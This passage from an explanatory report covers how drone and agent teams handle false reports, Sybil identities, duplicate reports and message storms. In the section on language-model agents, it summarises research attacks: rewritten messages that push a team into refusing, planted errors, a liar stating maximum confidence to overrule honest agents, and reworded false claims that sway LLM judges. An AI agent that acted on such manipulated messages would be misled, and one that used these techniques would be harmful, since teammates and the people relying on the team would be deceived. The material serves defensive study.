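Without an attack, the drones took 134 seconds on average to explore 90% of a map with no defence. With the quarantine, they averaged 155 seconds, or 16% longer, because they spent time checking data they could not yet confirm. Under the strong and stealth attacks, they took 164 seconds with the quarantine. They took 213 seconds with the less strict rule of trusting an identity after a sighting, because they kept going to verify what the fakes had reported.

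Honest drones revoked an honest teammate in two of the 80 missions that combined a team of 16 with a defence, or one mission in forty. There were no other cases in the full set of 2,350 missions, but that set includes missions without any defence, in which nobody could be revoked. One mistake happened after four of only 45 wall cells were wrong, and the other after a body was assigned to the wrong identity in a crowded tunnel. Each time, only one drone made the mistake, and the other 13 honest teammates kept using the victim's data.

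The rate would probably be higher outside a simulator. The simulated drones always knew exactly where they were, and the 2% threshold looks generous only because the worst honest drone in the calibration runs had an error rate of 0.04%. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical error of standard GPS as a standard deviation of about 0.3 metres. If two drones have independent errors of that size, their positions will disagree by more than 0.4 metres along a given axis about a third of the time. That is more than the two cells the audit allows, so many honest reports of walls could count as wrong.

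A flood also changes over time, unlike the simulated buildings. If Drone 4 reports a dry road at noon and Drone 5 finds it under water at one o'clock, both may be right. The rescue team's audit would have to compare reports made close together in time and allow for larger position errors. Either change would make false reports harder to catch.

### Checks between vehicles

Road vehicles that share sensor data face the same problem at higher speed. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) distinguishes plausibility checks from consistency checks. Plausibility checks compare a message with a model of how things behave. For example, a vehicle that reports a speed of 10 metres per second cannot have moved 100 metres in one second. Consistency checks compare messages with each other, usually from several senders. They need less knowledge of the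 subject but often depend on an honest majority nearby, and colluders who surround a victim can make the honest vehicles look like the liars. According to *VeReMi* (2018), a dataset for testing such detectors, one reason to prefer checks that use only the receiver's own data is that attackers cannot use false accusations to get an honest vehicle excluded.

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) built a consistency check for vehicles that share laser scans. Each vehicle sends a map that marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver looks for areas that one vehicle marks as free and another marks as occupied. It then merges the maps and compares them with the objects its software has detected, since a detected car should not be in free space. In simulations without this check, a single attacker succeeded in over 86% of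 attempts to add or hide an object. The check detected 91.5% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. If that rate applied to each scan, a vehicle scanning ten times a second would have a false alarm about every three seconds, which is too often to brake for each one.

The check works only if at least one honest vehicle sees the area, and an attacker can use the shared maps to find areas that none of them sees. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) points out that an attacker can use these maps to choose when and where to strike. The exploring drones have a similar weakness, since the stealth attacker uses shared positions and maps to work out where nobody is looking.

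*How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) reports that satellite-positioning errors alone can produce ghost vehicles when a car combines other vehicles' data with its own. Consistency checks may not easily distinguish these honest errors from attacks.

### Discarding extreme values

When a team only needs to agree on a number, such as the height of the river, each drone can ignore the most extreme values it receives without deciding who is lying. The best-known rule for this is W-MSR (weighted-mean subsequence reduced). The designer chooses F, the number of bad neighbours to tolerate. Each drone discards the F largest values above its own and the F smallest below it, or all the values on a side that has fewer than F. It then averages the rest with its own value.

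Suppose F, the assumed maximum number of bad neighbours, is 1 and Drone 4 measures the river at 3.0 metres. Its neighbours report 2.8, 3.1, 3.2 and 9.0. It discards 2.8 and 9.0, then averages the other two reports with its own reading, weighting all three equally, and gets 3.1. If the attacker adds a second identity that also reports 9.0, Drone 4 can discard only one of them, and its estimate rises to almost 4.6 metres. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) names a known upper limit on bad neighbours as a basic assumption of these rules, and a Sybil attack breaks that assumption.

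The rule also requires a suitable network. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), honest members are guaranteed to agree on a value within the range of their starting values if no member has more than F malicious neighbours and the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A network is (2F + 1)-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group has a member with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. Five drones that all hear each other meet this condition for F = 1, because the smaller of any two groups has at most two drones, and each of those hears at least three drones outside the group.

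*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience* (2022) explains that having many links does not guarantee agreement when agents discard extreme values. Suppose there are four drones on each bank of a river, all reporting honestly. Each drone hears the other three in its group and one drone on the opposite bank. If the east group measures 2 metres and the west group measures 4, each drone discards the single value from across the river as extreme, so the groups never agree.

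Mahesh and colleagues note that such rules protect one number or a few, whereas a map contains far more information. Averaging the positions of two roofs may give a point in the river. But a map has the advantage that each drone can check part of it directly.

### Recognising a transmitter by its signal

Agents can use radio signals to detect fake identities even when none of them can see the claimed positions. Messages from one antenna reflect off the same walls and arrive from the same directions, whatever names they carry. If one laptop is posing as Drones 9 to 12, the four drones' signals will look suspiciously alike. *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector based on this idea, built with commercial Wi-Fi radios. In experiments with real quadrotors and ground robots, it detected over 96% of the spoofed identities.

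This might help against the shadow attacker, whose fakes claim to be next to a real drone but transmit from somewhere else. Mahesh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but did not try it. Radio evidence also has limits. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) objects that passive methods need bulky equipment with several antennas, because a single antenna cannot measure a signal's direction finely enough. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) notes that noise makes any guarantee probabilistic. A compromised drone that lies under its own name also has a genuine signal.

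### What language-model agents can check instead

An LLM agent usually has no camera for checking another agent's claim, and the other agent has no body to observe. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a false report in the message itself or in the model that reads or writes it.

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, detect faulty messages using a model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier piece of text. They give each message to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and record how strongly each of its 32 attention heads responds, averaged over the model's layers. Six simple classifiers then estimate whether the message contains false facts, bad logic, irrelevant material, bias, unclear wording or poor writing. He and colleagues trained the classifiers on over 20,000 messages, in which each bad example had exactly one of these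 faults. The system blocks a message if any score exceeds its threshold.

In a team of four fully connected agents answering physics questions, one attack rewrote messages to make the team refuse to answer. It succeeded 94.6% of the time without the filter and 23.5% with it. Attacks that planted errors caused wrong answers 64% to 75% of the time without the filter and 47% to 49% with it, close to the team's 43% error rate with the filter and no attack. The filter also worked when the agents ran on GPT-4o, because the model that does the checking can be separate from the agents. It separated good messages from bad more clearly than asking GPT-4o to rate them, and took 0.41 seconds per message instead of 11.71.

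He and colleagues also removed any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. This removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. But an agent that lies only half the time would normally stay well below 80%. He and colleagues discuss attackers who first build up trust or write messages to evade the filter, but did not test either.

The filter is weakest on facts, which matter most to the rescue team. In the training set, the fact score flagged 91% of messages with false facts but also 33% of messages without them. At those rates, if one message in ten is false, about three-quarters of the flagged messages will be true. He and colleagues therefore send doubtful cases to a second model with access to Google Search. A search can answer a physics question, but it is unlikely to show whether the river road flooded ten minutes ago.

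Another approach gives more weight to agents that are more likely to be right. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The agents then choose the answer whose supporters are most confident on average, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie. The researchers measured confidence in two ways, by asking the agent and by training a classifier on its hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes.

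With six of seven agents faulty, the version based on hidden states reached the right team answer every time, both on school mathematics and on questions about which requests are safe to answer. The classical limit is two faulty agents in seven. However, the faulty agents in these tests were weaker models that answered honestly but often wrongly, rather than attackers. Each test also had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. The results therefore show that the method can find the one competent agent in a group, but they don't show that it can withstand six agents that lie deliberately.

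Stated confidence did much worse on the safety questions, where the team was right only 20% to 40% of the time. In an earlier trial with the same questions and models but no confidence weights, a fully connected team was right 80% of the time. A single liar could also overrule any number of honest agents by stating the highest confidence. If six honest agents state 0.9 and the liar states 1.0, all six adopt the liar's answer. Hidden states are harder to fake, but only whoever runs the model can read them, so an agent from another organisation could still send a false score.

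LLM agents can sometimes get closer to direct observation by going to the source. An agent told that a meeting is cancelled can ask the organiser through a channel it already trusts, and one told that a program passes its tests can run the tests. This takes longer than scoring the message, and it works only if the sender does not also control the source.

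## How can a system tell a repeated report from an independent one?

Suppose the command post receives three reports of a fire at the sawmill. They may be one message from Drone 4 that the radio network delivered three times. They may come from three agents that all heard about the fire from Drone 4. Or Drones 4, 5 and 6 may each have seen flames. The first two cases should each count as one observation, because only separate observations corroborate each other. The reports can read the same in all three cases, so the system needs to know where each one came from.

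### Three reports of a fire

The odds of a fire are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't. Suppose a report is four times as likely to arrive if the sawmill is burning as if it isn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4, so three multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Three copies of one report multiply the odds by only 4, because the extra copies would match the original whether or not it was true. If the odds were 1 to 50 beforehand, three independent reports raise the probability of a fire to 56%, while three copies raise it to 7%.

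*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule using only the reports themselves can give the right probability both when one report is a copy and when the reports are independent. Suppose two reports, each 70% reliable, agree on a claim that was equally likely to be true or false. The probability that the claim is true is 70% if one report is a copy of the other and 84.5% if they are independent. A rule that uses only the two reports gives the same answer in both cases, so it is off by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

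Many reports are only partly independent. Drones 4 and 5 may fly separately but run the same software, which mistakes the same red roof for flames. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models reports that share a source but also contain errors of their own. The table applies this model to the sawmill, assuming that reports are right 80% of the time and that the odds are 1 to 50 before any report arrives.

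| Correlation between the reports | Three agreeing reports multiply the odds by | Probability of a fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9.1 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 10% |
| 1 (copies) | 4 | 7% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the extra weight. But counting each source only once can discard real evidence. Shao and his co-authors gave LLMs groups of reports that carried the same source label but had independent errors. When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost exactly in all 744 cases, and their estimates were further from the correct probability than without the instruction. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the rule on independent reports, but better on copies.

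### Recognising the same message

Repeated messages are the easiest to recognise because the sender can label them. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, describe a procedure for web services. In the rescue team it would work like this:

1. Drone 4 gives its sighting a random key and uses the same key whenever it sends that sighting again.
2. The command post looks for the key in its store of keys already seen. If the key is new, the command post saves it with a fingerprint of the content, opens an incident and keeps a copy of its reply.
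3. If the key and fingerprint are both in the store, the command post repeats its earlier reply and changes nothing. If it is still processing the first copy, it returns an error instead.
4. If the key is in the store but the content differs, the command post rejects the message with an error.
5. The command post deletes the key after a published period.

The system must look up the key and save it in a single step. Otherwise, if two copies of a report arrive together, it can find the key missing for both and open two incidents.

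The sender could instead check the map before resending, but this fails if the first message is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with LLM agents using simulated services for payments, email and similar tasks. When a request timed out but took effect later, frontier models created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Typically they checked, found nothing and resent the request, and then the original also went through. Attaching keys to every such request cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across the faults tested.

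Keys prevent duplicates only if the sender reuses the same key when it retries. Agents that retried a delayed request with its original key caused no duplicates in 432 attempts. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent's name, the action, the content and a time slot. The agent must still save the key, because computing it again in the next slot gives a different one. If the same agent sent two genuine orders for one blanket each in the same slot, they would also share a key, and the system would drop the second as a duplicate.

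Some operations need no key because they are idempotent, meaning that repeating them changes nothing further. Repeating "set the number of people on this roof to two" leaves the count at two, but repeating "add two people" raises it again. A late repeat of an idempotent update can still overwrite newer information. If Drone 5 has since corrected the number to five, an old message from Drone 4 sets it back to two. Each update therefore needs a version number so that the command post can ignore updates older than the record.

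### When the store forgets too soon

A system that deletes message keys can process an old message as a new one. AWS's *Outage recovery scenarios in Amazon SQS* describes a queue that detects duplicates for five minutes and treats a later retry as new. Suppose the command post also deletes each key after five minutes. It receives a sighting from Drone 4 at 12:00, but its acknowledgement is lost, so Drone 4 passes another copy to Drone 2. Drone 2 then loses contact and can't deliver the copy until 12:07. The command post has deleted the key by then, so it opens a second incident, and Vehicle B drives to a roof that Vehicle A is already evacuating.

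The window must be at least as long as the sender's retry period plus the longest possible delay. If Drone 4 retries for three minutes and a relay can hold a message for ten, the command post needs a window of at least 13 minutes. It has room for a much longer one. Eleven agents that each send two messages a second produce about 1.9 million keys a day, which take up about 30 megabytes at 16 bytes each, not counting the stored replies.

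But if there is no limit on the delay, no window is certain to be long enough. The command post can quarantine any message older than the window. This keeps late copies from opening incidents, but it also delays genuine sightings that a drone stored while it was out of contact.

### Matching reports by place, time and content

Two callers who see the same family on a roof will not use the same key, so the coordinator has to decide from the place, time and content whether their reports concern one incident. It can err by merging two real incidents or by splitting one incident into several.

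Suppose phone positions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15 metres north–south and the same east–west. If the coordinator merges reports up to 40 metres apart, it wrongly splits 17% of pairs about the same roof and wrongly merges 70% of pairs about roofs 20 metres apart. Reducing the limit to 20 metres lowers wrongful merges to 25% but raises wrongful splits to 64%. The time limit has the same trade-off. If it is too long, the coordinator can merge reports about a family rescued at noon with reports about another family that reaches the same roof at two o'clock. If it is too short, every late call opens a new incident.

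The content of the reports can help, for example if one caller describes a red roof and the other a flat one. But people describe the same scene differently, and neighbouring families in a flood may describe much the same thing. Sending a drone to look can resolve the question, but it takes time to get there.

A wrong merge is also more serious than a wrong split, because it may leave a family behind rather than waste a journey. If leaving a family behind is 20 times as bad as wasting a journey, the coordinator should merge two reports only when it is more than about 95% sure that they match (20/21 ≈ 0.952).

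When a system merges reports of the same incident, it should keep each report. If Drones 4 and 5 independently see the same roof, the map should show one incident with two independent reports. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) takes a similar rule from the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence. Reviewers link all reports of one study but keep the useful information from each. For the rescue team, that information might be a second caller's remark that someone on the roof cannot walk.

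### Why the origin must travel with the report

Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two reports share an origin. Bara tested this with LLM reports on the revenue of fictional companies. A program replaced the explanation in each report with one of several standard texts, without changing the estimate or the evidence behind it. A filter then grouped reports by how similar their explanations were. In the conditions designed to mislead it, the filter merged 62% of pairs from different sources and split 85% of pairs from the same source. At every similarity threshold, at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher. The stress test was deliberately artificial, so the rates may not apply to ordinary reports.

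Each report should therefore record who made the observation, when, and which earlier reports it draws on. A drone that relays a report leaves this record unchanged, and a drone that adds its own observation adds a new entry. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) counts two claims as independent only if each has at least one known original source and they have none in common. If Drone 5 reports a fire only because it read Drone 4's sighting on the map, both reports lead back to Drone 4 and count as one.

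Without this information, an agent can even mistake its own report for confirmation. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, 2015) describes a diner who rates a restaurant highly and persuades a second diner to try it. The second diner also rates it highly, and the first takes this as confirmation and posts another good rating. In the rescue team, Drone 4 might see smoke and multiply the odds of a fire by 4. If Drone 5 merely repeats the report and Drone 4 counts it as a new observation, Drone 4 will have multiplied the odds by 16 based on a single observation.

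LLM agents make similar mistakes. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read the same feed, and their agreement looked like independent support. The team accepted rumours more than half the time, whether the agents voted or an LLM judge with access to the original material decided.

Bara measured how overconfident a team becomes when it ignores where its reports came from. Agents estimated a company's revenue from a memo, and a formula combined their estimates into a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. With one report, the range contained it 94% of the time. When 32 reports on the same memo were treated as independent, the range was so narrow that it contained the true value only 26% of the time. Allowing for the shared memo raised this to at least 85%. The remaining error arose largely because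 the agents ran on the same model and tended to misread a memo in the same way. Allowing for that too returned the rate to between 94% and 95%. The study used one small model and one type of document, so the size of the effect may differ with other models or documents.

Tracking origins makes messages longer and requires each agent to remember what it has already received from whom. *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020), which deals with teams of moving sensors, describes removing shared information as usually computationally heavy. Tracking also reveals who called, which may deter people who want to stay anonymous.

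Reports with separate origins are not necessarily independent, because two drones may mistake the same reflection for flames. A sender can also invent an origin, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a report even when the claim is unauthenticated. The observer should therefore sign the original observation, and relays should pass on the signature. This stops a relay from attributing an invented sighting to another drone, but it does not stop a Sybil attack, in which one attacker sends reports under many identities.

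### Attacks on deduplication

An attacker can get repeats of a false report past a filter for identical text by rewording them. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), LLM judges assessed false claims about invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a claim true 11% of the time after one report, 59% after three identical copies and 100% after three differently worded versions. It took account of a note that the copies came from one source, but two locally run models ignored the note. Counting sources in ordinary software is therefore safer than asking a model to discount copies.

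The rescue team's software could treat all unsigned reports of one incident as a single source until a drone has checked the scene. An attacker would then gain nothing by rewording a false report. But three honest callers who each saw the fire would together multiply the odds of a fire by only 4 instead of 64.

A false report can also cause a system to discard true ones that arrive later. Suppose an attacker reports that everyone on a roof is safe, and the coordinator keeps only the first report of each incident. It then discards a later call about an injured woman on that roof as a duplicate. The remedy is to use deduplication only for counting witnesses, keep every report, and send a drone when two conflict. This takes more storage and drone flights, and an attacker can create conflicts on purpose.

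The same thing can happen with keys. An attacker who guesses the key of Drone 4's next message can use it first, so that the real message looks like a repeat. Jena and Dalal recommend random keys, which are hard to guess, and suggest combining each key with information about the sender that only the server knows. The attacker's key would then no longer collide with Drone 4's. This adds little work for signed members, but the command post has to be able to tell senders apart.

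A system can mistake a new message for a repeat and drop it even when there is no attacker. AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS* describes a queue that can identify repeats by hashing the message body but not its separate attributes. If a drone puts the address in the body and the number of people in an attribute, the queue will treat an update from two people to five as a repeat. Giving each update a new key avoids this, as does hashing every field.

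Comparing reports also takes time, which an attacker can use up. If the coordinator compares every report with every other, 10,000 fake reports require about 50 million comparisons. At a thousandth of a second each, that takes almost 14 hours. The coordinator can instead divide the town into 400 squares and compare reports only within a square and its neighbours. If the fakes are spread evenly, this takes about 19 minutes.

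The attacker can respond by placing all the fakes in one square, which brings the total back to 50 million comparisons. A cap of 50 comparisons per report would cut the work to about eight minutes, and rate limits on each account would reduce it further. But a true report from that square may then go unmatched and wait in quarantine, so the attacker can still choose which neighbourhood gets slower help.

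## Why does message traffic sometimes grow until a team stops working?

Message traffic overwhelms a team when messages trigger further messages faster than the team can process them. This happens when every agent answers every other, when relays repeat what they hear, when senders retry, or when each reply in a conversation prompts another. All four behaviors are useful in moderation, and a message storm can start without an attacker.

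If each of n agents sends a message to every other agent, one round takes n(n − 1) messages. The rescue team's eleven members need 110, and a team of 22 would need 462. If the other members instead report to the coordinator, which sends each of them a summary, a round takes 2(n − 1) messages, or 20 for the rescue team. But members can't exchange reports this way if the coordinator stops working.

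### Relays that repeat what they hear

The simplest way to spread an alarm by radio is flooding, in which every agent that hears the message for the first time transmits it once. To do this, agents must recognise copies. If eleven agents within range of each other retransmitted every copy they heard, one transmission would lead to ten more, then a hundred, then a thousand.

Ni, Tseng and colleagues (1999), in *The Broadcast Storm Problem in a Mobile Ad Hoc Network*, showed that even one transmission per agent can be too many. If every radio reaches a circle of the same size, a relay at the very edge of the sender's circle extends coverage by 61% of a circle, and an average relay extends it by 41%. A relay that has already heard the message twice adds about 19%, and one that has heard it four times adds about 5%. In a crowded area, most relays therefore repeat the message to agents that already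 have it.

The relays also compete for the channel, because those near one sender are often near each other. With six or more relays around a sender, the chance that every one of them competes with a neighbour is over 80%. If two transmit at once, they garble each other's messages. These radios cannot detect a collision while sending, so they keep transmitting the whole message even after it is ruined.

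One remedy is for each relay to wait a short random time and count the copies of the message it receives. If a third copy arrives before the wait ends, the relay cancels its own transmission. In simulations with 100 radios, this method reached about as many radios as flooding did. It avoided 27% to 67% of the retransmissions where radios were dense, but only 8% to 20% where they were sparse. Relays that knew the senders' positions did better still. Tseng, Ni and Shih, in *Adaptive Approaches to Relieving Broadcast Storms*, later proposed adjusting the threshold to local conditions, because a fixed threshold suits only some densities.

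Ni and his co-authors did not consider attackers, who could use the counting rule to block a message. Suppose Drone 2 is the only link between Drone 4 and the command post. If an attacker near Drone 2 quickly repeats Drone 4's alarm twice, the count reaches three and Drone 2 cancels its own transmission, so the alarm never reaches the command post.

### Retries that multiply

Suppose a caller's phone sends a report to a public server, which passes it to the coordinator, which writes it to the map. The phone, server and coordinator each make up to three attempts. If the map stops responding, the coordinator tries three times for each request from the server, and the server tries three times for each request from the phone. One report can reach the map 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives a figure of 243 for three tries at each of five layers.

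The usual advice is to retry at only one layer. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter in its book on running large services, recommends the layer directly above the failing one. In the example, only the coordinator would retry, and the map would receive three requests instead of 27. The coordinator must then return an error that stops the server and the phone from retrying.

Retries also pile up over time, even when the number of new requests stays the same. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, from the same book, describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. The 100 that fail are retried a second later along with 10,100 new requests, so 200 fail, then 300.

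### Conversations that keep going

Replies can multiply in the same way. Let b be the average number of messages that each message triggers. The first message leads to b replies on average, and those lead to b² more. The average total is 1 + b + b² + …, which equals 1/(1 − b) if b is below 1. The average is 10 messages at b = 0.9 and 100 at b = 0.99. If b is 1 or more, the average is infinite.

A small change in the team can therefore have a large effect on message traffic. Suppose each recipient of a group message independently has a 9% chance of replying to the whole group.

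| Team size | Average replies per message (b) | Average total messages |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 13 | 1.08 | No limit |

A short test could miss the problem in the team of 13. About 84% of its conversations would still die out by chance, so a tester who started five would have a 43% chance of seeing them all die out.

LLM agents are especially prone to runaway message traffic because they can reply to almost any message, including a thank-you, whereas a conventional program replies only when its protocol requires it. One conversation between agents lasted nine days. On the Microsoft Research platform, one planted accusation set off hundreds of comments.

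Each message also takes more computation as the conversation grows. LLMs process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an agent's context is the text its model can use at one time. Suppose each of eleven agents sends every other agent a 200-token message in each of ten rounds. If the agents read each message once, they process 220,000 tokens in total. If they keep the whole conversation in context and reprocess it every round, the total is about 1.2 million, unless the software caches some of the work. Once the context is full, the software has to drop or shorten some of the text, which may include the original task or an important report.

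### Why a storm can outlast its trigger

A team doesn't always recover when a burst of traffic ends. The overload can set off a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger is gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*.

Suppose the map server handles 30 requests a second and normally receives 15. Senders wait five seconds for a reply and make up to three attempts. A burst then fills the queue with more than 150 requests, which is over five seconds' work. The server now answers each request after its sender has stopped waiting, so senders try three times for every report. Even after the burst ends, 15 new reports a second produce 45 requests a second, so the queue keeps growing. Deduplication stops the repeats from opening new incidents, but the server still has to receive and look up each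 one.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load below which a system always recovers once the trigger is gone:

safe load = normal capacity / (w_L × w_C)

Here w_L is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If senders retry without limit, no load is safe. With three attempts per request and no loss of capacity, the map server's safe load is 30/3 = 10 requests a second. Its normal load of 15 is above that, so the server works well until something overloads it.

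The factor w_C matters because overload can slow a system down as well as add work. At Twitter, a longer queue used more memory, so the service spent more time freeing memory and less time processing the queue, which then grew further. An LLM team could have a similar problem, since models generally take longer to process longer conversations.

Huang and his co-authors searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 such failures at 11 organisations, counting the Twitter case. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported failures. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable, and one IBM outage lasted more than three days. The researchers often had to judge from incomplete descriptions, and companies mostly publish reports on serious incidents, so the study is weak evidence of how common milder cases are.

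Owners often run systems above the safe load because staying below it is expensive. The map server, for example, would have to leave two-thirds of its capacity idle. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulators to predict when a service is at risk, which at least lets owners take the risk knowingly.

The team can break the loop and recover if the senders stop retrying, because the map server then receives 15 requests a second again and can clear its queue. Otherwise, the operators must add capacity or cut the load, sometimes to far below the level that caused the overload. Google gives the example of a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are still healthy, the load may have to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the others can restart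 and stay up.

### Delays and budgets for retries

The most common way to limit retries is to wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, four and eight. Each sender also varies its delays at random. Otherwise, eight drones that lost contact at the same moment would all retry together, and their messages would collide.

Designers usually cap the growing delay between retries, but Amazon points out that the senders then all keep retrying at the capped rate. Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, adds that waiting postpones work without removing it. Delays help when a few senders each wait for one request to finish before making the next, but they do little when new senders keep arriving, as in a flood, because each one makes its first attempt without knowing that the others are holding back. Because the delay grows with each failure, the report that has failed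 most often also waits longest, however urgent it is.

A retry budget instead limits the total number of retries. With three attempts per request, a failing service can receive almost three times its normal traffic. Google also stops a client from retrying once retries make up 10% of its requests, which limits traffic to about 1.1 times the normal level. Amazon uses a token bucket, in which each token is a permit to retry. Each retry uses up a token, and when the bucket is empty, the client can retry only at a fixed, slow rate.

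Such budgets work poorly when there are many small senders. Brooker's *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022) describes a simulation that divided the same total traffic among 10, 100 or 1,000 clients, each with a bucket that successful requests refilled. With more clients, each bucket emptied too slowly, so the clients behaved almost as if they had no budget. If every bucket starts with ten tokens, the rescue team's eleven members can send 110 retries before the limit takes effect, whereas 5,000 phones can send 50,000.

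A circuit breaker stops requests when too many have failed. Brooker simulated a version that blocks only retries. It started blocking at about half the intended failure rate because each client estimated that rate from its own few requests, and with more clients it started at an even lower rate. Amazon warns that breakers which stop all calls are difficult to test and can considerably lengthen recovery. Breakers also give attackers a new target, because if Drone 4 stops sending after five errors in a row, anyone who can cause those errors can silence it.

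All these controls depend on the sender's cooperation. An attacker's program will ignore them, so the receiver needs limits of its own.

### Limits per sender

A receiver can limit how much it accepts from each sender. This works well against one faulty drone that repeats itself endlessly, but badly against an attacker with many identities. Suppose the map server accepts one report a minute from each public account and can process 30 reports a second, or 1,800 a minute. An attacker with 1,800 accounts can use all of that capacity while keeping every account within its limit.

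With 3,600 accounts, the attacker sends 60 reports a second. If 100 honest callers a minute also report and the server drops the excess at random, about 49% of the honest reports get through. With 18,000 accounts, the share falls to about 10%. Lowering the limit for everyone slows the attacker only until they open more accounts. The limit has to apply to something harder to obtain in large numbers, such as a telephone number or an accountable owner.

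Refusing messages also takes work. Google notes that refusing a very simple request can use nearly as many resources as answering it, so a server can become overloaded while doing little except refusing. On the radio, refusing a message saves no capacity, because the message has already occupied the channel.

Message limits can also block an urgent, true report. Suppose each drone may send six messages a minute and Drone 4 reports its position every ten seconds. Those reports use its whole allowance, so the server rejects its report of an injured man on a roof. If the limit instead applies to whichever drone transmitted the message last, Drone 2 may use up its allowance relaying messages for others. A sighting that Drone 4 sends through Drone 2 is then lost, even if Drone 4 has sent nothing else. An attacker can cause the same problem by asking an LLM agent questions until its replies use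 up its allowance.

The team could count messages toward the original observer's limit and give sightings a separate allowance. But a drone over a crowded street may have more sightings to report than the allowance permits, and raising the allowance lets a compromised drone send more false ones.

### Choosing what to drop

When messages exceed capacity despite the limits, the server has to decide which to handle first and which to drop. Google gives each request one of four levels of importance, and an overloaded server refuses the least important requests first. If answering a request requires further requests, those inherit its level. Google usually sets the level close to where the request enters the system, so that every later service uses the same one.

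If senders choose their own priority levels, an attacker will mark every message urgent. The rescue team could protect messages from signed drones and vehicles against a flood of public reports by reserving 20 of the server's 30 requests a second for them. But if the attacker sent 60 reports a second, this would cut an honest caller's chance of getting through on each attempt from 49% to 16%. A woman on a roof who tried once a minute would need about six attempts on average, or roughly five minutes. Low-priority messages can matter too, since Vehicle B can make a wasted journey if a confirmation from Vehicle A arrives late.

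Handling the newest messages first can help an overloaded system. Google gives the example of a web search that has waited ten seconds. The user has probably refreshed the page, so an answer to the old request is wasted. But this can be dangerous during a flood rescue. A caller who reports people stranded on a roof can't send the report again if her phone battery dies. The people are still on the roof, but a server that takes the newest messages first would handle every newer report before hers.

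Dropping a message silently may also prompt the sender to retry, which brings back the load the server was shedding. The server should reply that it is overloaded and whether the sender should retry. For urgent reports, it could save the position and time before discarding the rest, so that a drone can check the location later. This requires some spare capacity, even during a message storm.

### Hop limits and rules for ending a conversation

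A hop limit stops a message after a set number of transmissions in a row. Each relay lowers a counter in the message, and the message is not passed on once the counter reaches zero. If eleven drones within range of each other mistakenly repeat every copy they receive, a limit of three stops the storm after 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 transmissions. With working duplicate detection, there would have been only eleven transmissions. But a limit of three also stops a genuine alarm from reaching a drone four hops away, and a hostile relay can reset the counter.

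In a conversation, the counter works only if each reply continues the count from the message it answers. With b = 1.08, a limit of ten levels gives about 14 messages on average; without the limit, the total had no bound. But if each of the eleven agents replied to the whole group whenever another agent sent a message, ten levels would allow about 1.1 billion messages. A team therefore also needs a cap on total messages or tokens per task.

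Reducing b is more effective than waiting for a limit to take effect. For instance, agents could reply only to a direct question or when they have new information, and never to an acknowledgement. If this rule removed half the replies in the team of 13, b would fall from 1.08 to 0.54, and the average conversation would take about two messages. But the agent itself decides whether its information is new. Software outside the agent can enforce simpler rules, such as addressing each message to one recipient, though others who needed the information may miss it.

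Any fixed limit can also close a discussion too early. Suppose the coordinator closes each discussion after 20 messages, and two drones use all 20 arguing about the position of a roof. If Drone 5 then sees that the people have moved to the next house, its message arrives after the discussion has closed. The team can let new observations reopen the discussion, but an attacker can then keep it open by sending invented ones.

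## What should agents do when they lose contact with each other?

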